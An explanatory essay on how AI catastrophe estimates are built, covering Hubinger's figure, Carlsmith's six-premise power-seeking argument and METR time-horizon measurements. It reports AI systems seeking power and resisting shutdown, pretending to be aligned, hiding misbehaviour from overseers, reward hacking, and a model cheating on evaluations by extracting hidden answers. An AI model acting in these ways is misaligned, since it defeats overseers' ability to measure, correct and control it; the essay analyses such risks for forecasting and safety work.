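# Which parts of AI catastrophe estimates are measured and which are argued

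## What an AI catastrophe estimate contains, and what counts as measured

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence causes a defined large harm by a given date. Researchers, company executives and forecasters have offered such figures, often called p(doom), for years. The harm is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. One estimate, from Evan Hubinger, reached a mass audience in September 2026. Hubinger leads the team at the AI company Anthropic that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the objectives their designers intend. When his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Hubinger backed him on X and wrote that AI could kill all humans. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* quotes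 him as adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

This figure is clearer than most. The harm is the death of everyone, the deadline is around 2036, and Hubinger gave the number as his own view, not Anthropic's. Other well-known figures are vaguer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but that phrase specifies neither the harm nor the date. According to the introduction to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast as they could. His figure is for takeover rather than extinction, and it is conditional on that pace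 of development. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Comparing or averaging 10%, 25% and 50% makes sense only after establishing what each is a probability of.

A defined harm and a deadline are normally enough to test a forecaster. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built his work on forecasting on this method, but Harford points out in the Financial Times in September 2026 that "set a deadline and wait" is a poor plan when the forecast is the death of all humans. Any confidence in the estimate therefore has to come from what went into it.

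Several critics say that AI catastrophe estimates rest on very little evidence. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that these probabilities come from priors and judgement, with no data or model behind them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Scribner reports that Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who himself gives a range of 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such figures are making a wild guess.

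The critics are right that nobody has measured the chance of extinction from AI, but Hubinger does have reasons for his concern. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under his forum name, evhub, he judged most current models "pretty well aligned" and explained why he still worried about later ones. He repeated the point after his September post. Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* quotes him describing the danger as "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", meaning systems far more capable than people that earlier AI systems had helped to build. This outlines an argument in steps, each of which can have its own probability.

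### Multiplying the steps

Human extinction has no past frequency for anyone to count. One way round this, which Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, describe, is to treat the unprecedented event as the end of a chain of more familiar ones and to multiply down the chain:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one step (a premise, or factor), assuming all the earlier steps have happened. For example, Hellman used a sequence of four events to estimate the chance that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis ends in nuclear war.

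A figure like Hubinger's might come from multiplying a chain of probabilities. The numbers in this example are invented, since his post gave only a total. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. If it arrives, it has a 40% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues objectives its designers did not intend. If it arrives and is misaligned, it has a 50% chance of killing everyone within that same decade.

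0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

Halving any one of the three factors halves the estimate from 10% to 5%, regardless of the factor's size. Halving the chance that superintelligence arrives gives 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05. Halving the chance of misalignment instead gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, and halving the last factor also gives 5%.

How much a factor adds to the uncertainty of the total depends on the top of its range divided by the bottom. The width of the range in percentage points is a poor guide. Ranges of 70% to 90% and 1% to 21% are both 20 points wide, but going from the bottom to the top multiplies the total by about 1.3 in the first case and by 21 in the second.

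Research that pins down some factors in an estimate can therefore leave the total almost as uncertain as before. For example, an estimate might multiply three factors, two with a twofold range and one with a twentyfold range. If all three are at their extremes together, the total spans 2 × 2 × 20, or 80-fold. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total spans about 23-fold (adding the squares of the logarithms and assuming the ranges have the same confidence level). If years of research then determined the two twofold factors exactly, the total would still span 20-fold.

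The formula works only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate who has survived the early ones is more likely to survive the later ones. A chain of AI steps can contain the same error. If people have already built a misaligned superintelligence, their precautions have failed at least once, and the estimated chance that the next precaution works should reflect that.

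A single chain of multiplied probabilities also covers only one route to catastrophe. In the comments under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger put less than 50% on each of several scenarios leading to catastrophe. The probabilities of separate routes add up, minus their overlap, so the total can be high even when the product for one route is small.

Amodei objects to single numbers for a different reason. He told CNN that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice" when it depends on choices still to come, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could...*. His view implies a very wide range for the human-response factor in the chain. More data would only partly narrow that range, because people have not yet made the decisions.

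### Four kinds of input

A measured input is a value obtained by observing the thing in question with a repeatable method. One example is the odds of dying in a plane crash, which Shendruk contrasts with p(doom) because they are based on more than a hundred years of aviation records.

An extrapolated input extends a measured trend beyond the data. A child's yearly height measurements can predict the next year's height quite well, but extending the same line to age forty gives a height far beyond any real adult's.

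An argued input rests on concepts, analogy or formal proof, with little or no observation of the thing itself. For example, we can know without asking anyone that at least two people in a village of 400 share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible birthdays. The claim that a new café by the station will do well because cafés by other stations do is also argued, but by analogy, and it is much less certain.

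An elicited probability is the number a person gives when asked how likely something is. In titotal's example, someone asks a friend called Ed for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about supervolcanoes, feels that 99% confidence in "no" would be arrogant, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's number is about 700 times too high, even though he honestly reported what he believed.

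The four are grades of support, but they don't rank neatly from strongest to weakest. "Elicited" means only that the number came from asking someone, and its value depends on what that person drew on. A geologist answering the same question would be passing on something close to a measurement. Beard and colleagues distinguish probability as a frequency from probability as a degree of belief, and say that someone who states a belief should still give reasons so that others can challenge them. Without those reasons, readers can't tell a 10% that summarises a long argument from a 10% like Ed's. Axios notes that inside an AI lab the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which is rather close to Ed's use of it. A large survey measures opinion precisely but doesn't show how well opinion tracks the risk.

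Gold complains that Hubinger's number "has no evidence behind it", but this confuses a lack of measurement with a lack of support. The village birthdays show the difference, as does a less tidy example from titotal. A writer on asteroid defence had suggested that it would be overconfident to put the chance of someone maliciously steering an asteroid into Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. titotal replies that hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, that the operation would need dozens or hundreds of people to cooperate, and that hitting a planet is much harder than missing one. No data on asteroid terrorism exist, but these arguments are good support for a number below 1 in 10,000.

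A measurement can be sound but irrelevant to the risk being estimated. Someone could count the deaths AI has caused so far and fit a curve to them. titotal expects that this would yield a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology, and the people worried about extinction are worried about future systems. Hubinger, who is one of them, calls the risk from current models low.

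### The linking assumption

An estimate usually depends on an unmeasured step, the linking assumption, to connect what somebody measured to what the estimate needs. Because that step is uncertain, even a very precise measurement can leave the estimate almost as uncertain as before.

Terrorism is a good test because data are plentiful. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, a pattern in which every tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. titotal extended this pattern to the whole human population, got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, and advised readers not to take the result very seriously. The pattern holds over three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension adds seven more. A very slight downward bend would lower the estimate by a factor of a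 thousand or more. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven orders of magnitude a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the result by a factor of 10^10.5, about thirty billion. The attacks are measured, but nearly all the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the assumption that the power law continues to hold beyond them.

Sometimes a whole factor in an estimate is unmeasured. Astronomers can estimate fairly well how often an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes Earth, but titotal notes that there is no reliable empirical way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect it. Estimates can also differ widely even when they use the same formula. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other by Fouchier,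 that used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

A dispute of this kind appears in the comments under Hubinger's essay. One hope for alignment is that people can use each trusted model to supervise its slightly more capable successor. Hubinger argued that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between a model and its successor keeps widening and the supervision gets harder. When asked what units he meant, he pointed to the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have been doubling at a regular pace.

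The commenter who had asked took the logarithm of the same data and got a straight line, which suggests a constant gap. Suppose the newer model completes a task half the time, and its predecessor completes tasks half as long half the time. If the task were split into two pieces, the predecessor would get both right a quarter of the time, which hardly suggests a widening gap. Hubinger replied that some work can't be split into pieces, and that overseeing a system smarter than oneself may be an example. They disagreed about how task length in hours relates to the difficulty of supervision, though neither questioned METR's measurements. The probability of misalignment depends heavily on who is right.

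Arguments also have to be linked to the AI systems companies actually train. Another commenter agreed with Hubinger that most mathematically possible agents with long-term goals would pretend to be aligned, but argued that this is little evidence about real systems, which come from a very particular training process and draw on human writing. That objection would hold even if the claim about possible agents were proved.

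### Small probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging means acting because of a tiny, unsupported chance of an enormous harm. Critics who call an argument a Pascal's mugging object that it relies entirely on the size of the harm, because a large enough harm multiplied by any probability, however arbitrary, is still large.

Techdirt filed its report on the September warnings, Moody (2026), *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, under "Pascal's-AI-wager". Hubinger's total of one in ten is not tiny, so that charge against it depends entirely on the claim that the figure is unsupported and that an honest estimate could just as well be one in a million. The charge applies better to claims about what a particular effort would achieve. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute that a fellow Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, is setting up. In *How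 worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The arithmetic is correct, since that is a thousandth of some eight billion people. But a cut a thousand times smaller would still save over eight thousand lives in expectation, enough to justify a good deal of mathematical work. The multiplication alone therefore can't show that the work isn't worthwhile. Only evidence about the size of the cut could do that, and Gowers presents the 0.1% as a hypothetical.

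The estimate for Yellowstone, one in 14,000, is also a small probability, but geologists can say where it comes from, and a new survey would probably adjust it without overturning it. A government can use it to decide how much protection is worth. A small probability that rests only on a story is much less useful for that decision. One new consideration might raise or lower it a thousandfold, and someone can often tell an equally well-supported story, with the same tiny probability, in which the same project makes the catastrophe more likely. Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, wanted higher standards of evidence for apocalyptic predictions than for others. He also saw that these standards are hard to meet, because nobody can verify such a prediction by experiment more than once. People can sometimes observe one of the factors, though, and when a small probability has only a story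 behind it, spending money on that observation is easier to defend than spending it as though the probability were known.

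## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gave a probability for each step behind his estimate, whereas Hubinger published only a total. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated a chance of about 5% that by 2070 AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power their designers never intended them to have. In a note dated May 2022, he raised this to more than 10% without saying which steps had changed.

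Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also models the world well enough to predict what would happen if it had more computing power or if people tried to switch it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but isn't strategically aware, because it models only the board.

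Each credence (degree of belief) in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true. All six numbers are Carlsmith's own judgements, and the last column lists what he drew on for each.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Extrapolated trends and other people's forecasts |
| 2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Argument |
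| 3. Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Argument, with a few observations of simple programs |
| 4. Damaging failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Argument, partly by analogy |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Argument |
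| 6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Value judgement |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Carlsmith deliberately defined APS systems broadly enough to include some that couldn't threaten humanity on their own. This broad definition makes the feasibility premise more likely to be true and the disempowerment premise less likely. Anyone who narrows it, for example to superintelligence, has to reconsider the credences for all six premises.

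### What supports each premise

Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility is a forecast that he doesn't argue for in the report. He bases it on expert and personal opinion and on investigations at Open Philanthropy, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that extrapolates partly from trends in computing power. Feasibility is the only premise supported by a measured trend. He also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast in April 2021 put the first artificial general intelligence in 2038, and a set of expert forecasts from 2017, to which he gives little weight. The expert forecasts show how much the answers can depend on the question. The median chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was over 30% or over 50%, depending on how the surveyors asked. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, which sounds like much the same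 thing, it was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith can imagine going somewhat below 65%, but thinks anything under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

Carlsmith argues that there will be incentives to build APS systems mostly because planning is useful. Running a company, designing an experiment and winning a war all involve choosing actions by their likely results, so a machine that can't plan would be much less valuable. Training a general planner may also be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, and planning may emerge in a sophisticated system whether or not anyone wants it. His 20% doubt comes from the poor record of arguments that a machine will have to plan to do a task because humans do. People might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of their surroundings, but the cars of 2021 managed without much of it. Companies might automate even a chief executive's job with a set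 of narrow systems, though he notes that together these could amount to an APS system. Unlike the later premises, this one becomes fairly easy to observe once companies start buying and selling APS systems.

The 40% for alignment difficulty concerns only the circumstances a deployed system actually meets. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build an APS system that wouldn't seek unintended power under any physically possible circumstances, but developers have some control over the ones it meets in deployment. They can limit what the system is able to do, monitor it, and arrange matters so that cooperation serves its objectives. He is unsure how hard the easier task of preventing power-seeking in deployment is, and how often a system that fails at it would still look attractive enough to deploy, since ordinary testing should expose many of the bad ones.

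Carlsmith still gives reasons to expect trouble. Developers train systems on stand-ins for what they want, and a system can do well on the stand-in without achieving the goal. One program, rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure of success doesn't guarantee that a system learns the right objective. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any objective, so a planner with the wrong objective has a reason to seek these forms of power. Carlsmith calls this idea, known as instrumental convergence, an empirical claim, and he lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. The boat-race behavior was observed in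 a simple game. Applying it to systems that outperform the best humans requires assuming that similar failures would occur in them, and Carlsmith supports that assumption by argument.

If safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, Carlsmith puts 65% on unintended power-seeking that does more than $1 trillion of damage in total, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He explains the pressure to deploy such systems with an analogy in which scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory. The chimps will design vaccines or military strategies for anyone who offers the right rewards. With a pandemic raging and rivals already using the chimps, somebody will take the risk. Having more developers makes it likelier that one of them is careless, and climate change makes Carlsmith pessimistic about international coordination.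 He leaves a 35% chance of avoiding this outcome, mainly because people may learn from warning shots, the systems may have limited abilities, and everyone involved has strong reasons to prevent such damage.

Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that AI failures causing a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the much larger harm of permanently disempowering nearly everyone. He considers how a system could use money, computing power, secrecy, and factories or people to do physical work. Humans would try to stop it, probably with help from other AI systems, and he mentions nuclear weapons and human cloning as dangerous technologies they have held back from before. But more capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch, so there could be fewer warnings just as the danger grows. Careful developers may also fall behind careless ones. For the 40% itself, he says little more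 than that things would look dire by then and that the world might still respond effectively. These considerations are sensible, but none of them yields a number, so a reader who agreed with them all could as easily choose 20% or 70%.

The last premise is that humanity's future would lose most of its value if AI systems took permanent control against people's wishes. Carlsmith gives this a probability of 95%, though he admits he hasn't thought about the number very much. Someone who believes that every sufficiently intelligent being comes to value the right things could doubt the premise. Carlsmith doesn't find that convincing, because he thinks a machine built to lose at chess won't discover as it grows more intelligent that it ought to win. No measurement of AI systems would settle the question. Raising the probability to 100% takes the total from 5.1% to 5.4%, and only a much lower probability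 would change the total substantially.

### Which premises move the total

The probabilities for alignment difficulty, damaging failures and disempowerment multiply to about 0.10, so these three premises lower the total much more than the other three, whose probabilities multiply to about 0.49.

| Change to Carlsmith's credences | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility certain | 7.9% |
| Feasibility and incentives certain | 9.9% |
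| Both certain; alignment difficulty, damaging failures and disempowerment halved | 1.2% |
| Both certain; the same three at 80% each | 49% |

If everyone became certain that APS systems were feasible and that companies were eager to build them, the overall estimate would not quite double. Depending on the next three credences, which rest almost entirely on argument, the estimate could then be anywhere from 1.2% to 49%. Neither end of that 39-fold range requires an absurd number for any single premise.

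Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% in 2022. By the same arithmetic, certainty about feasibility would have raised it only to 7.9% with the other premises unchanged. Greater confidence that the systems would arrive therefore can't explain the increase unless it also changed his mind about a later premise or about scenarios the six premises don't cover.

The table's main weakness is that it holds the other premises fixed, when an early arrival of APS systems could well change them. Carlsmith's credences for the later premises cover every arrival date up to 2070, so they would not change on learning only that the systems arrive by then, but they would change on learning that the systems arrive decades early. His 40% for alignment difficulty allows for the progress researchers might make in 50 years, and an early arrival would remove most of that time. It would also leave more time before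 2070 for something to go wrong. On the other hand, an early system would have less to take over, because the world would have fewer automated factories and weapons. The 7.9% and 9.9% therefore show what feasibility and incentives contribute by themselves, and are not an updated estimate.

Carlsmith ran a rougher test himself, putting low and high values into all the premises, and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Moderate changes to each premise are enough to cover that range, since six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1% and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and with which considerations he had in mind. In the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) on the Effective Altruism Forum, he gave the low end of the range as 0.1%, a tenth of the figure in the later version,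 although the central estimate was 5% in both.

He had also tried, "hazily" in his word, to allow for two general doubts: detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it. He doesn't say how much either doubt changed any credence, so someone who replaces one of his numbers with a better-supported one can't tell how much of this general caution they are also removing.

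### An interactive version of the chain

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an online model of the six premises, which a team from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built in Analytica, a visual modelling program. A visitor moves a slider for each premise, and the model shows the probability that that premise and all the earlier ones are true. One example setting gives a 0.37% probability that all of them are true. The team's written summary has seven conditions instead of six, because it separates the deployment of misaligned systems from their ability to cause a global catastrophe. It also describes disempowerment as a failure of the human response, which makes it clearer what evidence would bear on that condition.

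The model includes probability estimates from AI safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review the report. Their median estimate of the overall risk is 9.15%. The team fitted a curve to their answers, which implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17% and about 5% above 27%. The curve describes opinion among invited reviewers, and people who work on AI safety are more likely than most to think the risk is high.

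Visitors can also weigh the chain against "outside view" arguments, which judge AI by comparing it with similar events rather than step by step. A weight of 3 makes the chain count three times as much as the comparisons. Visitors supply both the weight and the probability that the comparisons suggest, so the model adds consistency but no new data. It may be most useful for finding out where two people disagree. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a model of this kind helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara after decades of deadlock. A few reviewers have no total in the AI version because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem, a disagreement that the sliders can't express.

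### Objections to the chain

An estimate of 5% implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe happens by 2070. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this was far too confident. In the forum discussion of the draft, he suggested that the multiple-stage fallacy might be the cause. This fallacy is splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a moderate-looking probability, and multiplying them to get a total that is much too low. It happens partly because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. A person who never goes above 90% can give at most 53% to a claim split into six steps and 28% to the same claim split into twelve.

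Another part is ignoring correlation, which was probably the error in Nate Silver's forecast about Trump. Suppose, hypothetically, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, alignment difficulty, damaging failures and disempowerment each have a 70% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who judges the three separately will put each at 40% and multiply to get 6.4%. The correct figure is half of 0.7³ plus half of 0.1³, or about 17%. Their estimate is too low by a factor of nearly three, even though their average for each premise is right, because each premise that comes true is evidence that alignment is hard and so makes the others more likely.

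Carlsmith knew about both problems and tried to avoid them. He says, for example, that damaging failures are much more likely if alignment is difficult. It is harder to judge whether his 40% for disempowerment takes enough account of people having already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage.

A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In the report, Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the forum discussion, he said only that he didn't see them as more than about half the risk. If they were half, the total would double to about 10%, the same as if feasibility and incentives were certain.

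His main defence of the method is that using fewer steps can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, someone who forecasts it in one go may not notice them all. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, said that good forecasters often break questions down because people tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic. He added that a list of several routes to disaster, each not too improbable, can also mislead. Paul Christiano took a position between the two sides in the same thread. He argued that most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen, so the probability has to come from the argument for this one, which does need several things to be true. But he thought it better to estimate a single cause directly if it would make several steps come true together.

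To check his own bias, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a disempowerment that amounts to existential catastrophe, and again got about 5%. He then reversed both versions to be about avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. This is weak evidence that the original is unbiased, because he already knew the total he was comparing against and concedes that he had got used to thinking in six premises. The credences in the reversed six-premise version are also just the original ones subtracted from 100%. A proper test would give each version to a separate group of people who hadn't seen the others.

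Reversing the premises also doesn't answer an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the forecaster Eli Lifland, who think that survival may be the outcome that needs many things to go right. Lifland argues that people are safe only once no developer anywhere will deploy a dangerous system. If twenty developers each have a 95% chance of never doing so, and their chances are independent, the chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If they all use the same methods and succeed or fail together, it is 95%. Carlsmith's premises do cover every developer, since they are about whether "some" deployed systems fail, but a reader can easily picture one system in one laboratory and choose a number to match. Each reversed premise is that one step towards catastrophe won't happen. Any one of them being true is enough for safety, so survival looks just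 as easy as before.

Carlsmith replied to Lifland that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in many factors unrelated to misaligned AI, such as misuse of aligned systems and other extinction risks. He agreed, though, that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for a world in which nobody deploys misaligned systems. He seems right to concede this. Lifland's framing doesn't change the mathematics, but it makes people think about the number of developers, which can matter a lot, as the example shows.

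Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue against using one formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors for every kind of AI catastrophe, because it obscures the differences between mechanisms. A terrorist might do enormous harm with an AI system that works as intended. People might also hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back, without any accident that causes a trillion dollars in damage. Carlsmith's six premises cover neither case, and he explicitly excludes scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

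This doesn't refute Carlsmith, who claimed to estimate only one route. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe routes to catastrophe as sequences of steps that each need separate support, and they decline to put a number on extinction. But their argument is a reason not to quote Carlsmith's 5% as the chance of catastrophe from AI in general. A general figure would have to include the other routes, and the same evidence could matter a great deal for one route and hardly at all for another. For instance, how well AI systems act without supervision is central to Carlsmith's argument, but a terrorist who directs every step may not need a system that can act unsupervised.

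## Task time horizons and the capability premise

Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility was a forecast about machines that nobody could yet test. Since 2025, METR's time horizons have given forecasters a measure of a model's ability, expressed as a length of human working time. The time horizon is probably the best-measured input in any AI catastrophe estimate, but it describes success on a set of mostly software tasks, which is very different from the ability to take power from people.

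### How METR makes the measurement

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In January 2026, METR released an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). Each task is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success, so a computer can score it.

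METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these times are probably too long, because the contractors start without any background on the project. A two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

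Next, the model attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it act over many steps. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts per task for the original measurements, and METR now makes six. Reviewers look through suspicious attempts for cheating before METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. For a task of length t, the curve gives

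P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here a reflects how capable the model is, and b is how steeply its success falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length t at which the curve crosses 50%, where log₂ t = a/b. The curve crosses 80% where a − b·log₂ t = ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). If b is 0.7, that factor is about four, and a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

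A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

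METR also tries to choose tasks that nobody can easily split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This somewhat weakens the commenter's argument to Hubinger that a weaker model could keep up with its successor by doing a task in two halves, because that wouldn't work for most of the tasks behind the trend.

### The series so far

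| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

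The Claude models are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The other rows are METR's values from January, before it corrected a statistical mistake in March.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January data show a similar doubling time for 2019 to 2025, 196 days. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Extrapolations therefore depend heavily on the starting date. Going from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, takes five doublings. A model would reach that point in the summer of 2028 if each doubling took 196 days, or in early 2027 if each took 89.

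The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. On METR's previous suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days for a largely overlapping set of models. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which is normal when tasks are added without a rigid selection rule.

METR treats each task's human completion time as exactly known, even where only one or two people finished the task. An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every task length also doubles every model's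 horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for that.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. It mostly does, but difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the rapid growth in those two years may come from the tasks rather than the models. This wouldn't explain the growth in horizons since then, from one hour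 to twelve.

### Where the measurement runs out

Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The logistic curve also needs a good number of failures to locate its crossing points, and the best models now fail at few of the tasks. This is why Opus 4.6's interval is so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Time horizons beyond that point are extrapolated rather than measured.

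A model's measured success rate can also depend on how evaluators count cheating. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Suppose that in ten attempts at a long task a model succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating.

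Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do the job, but it may underestimate the capabilities relevant to catastrophe, because finding an answer that a system was designed to hide is a skill that could be dangerous.

The scaffold can make just as much difference. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it ran with specialised software, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The neutral score is better for comparing models, but anyone who wants to misuse a model will look for the best scaffold they can get, so neither score alone is enough to judge the danger.

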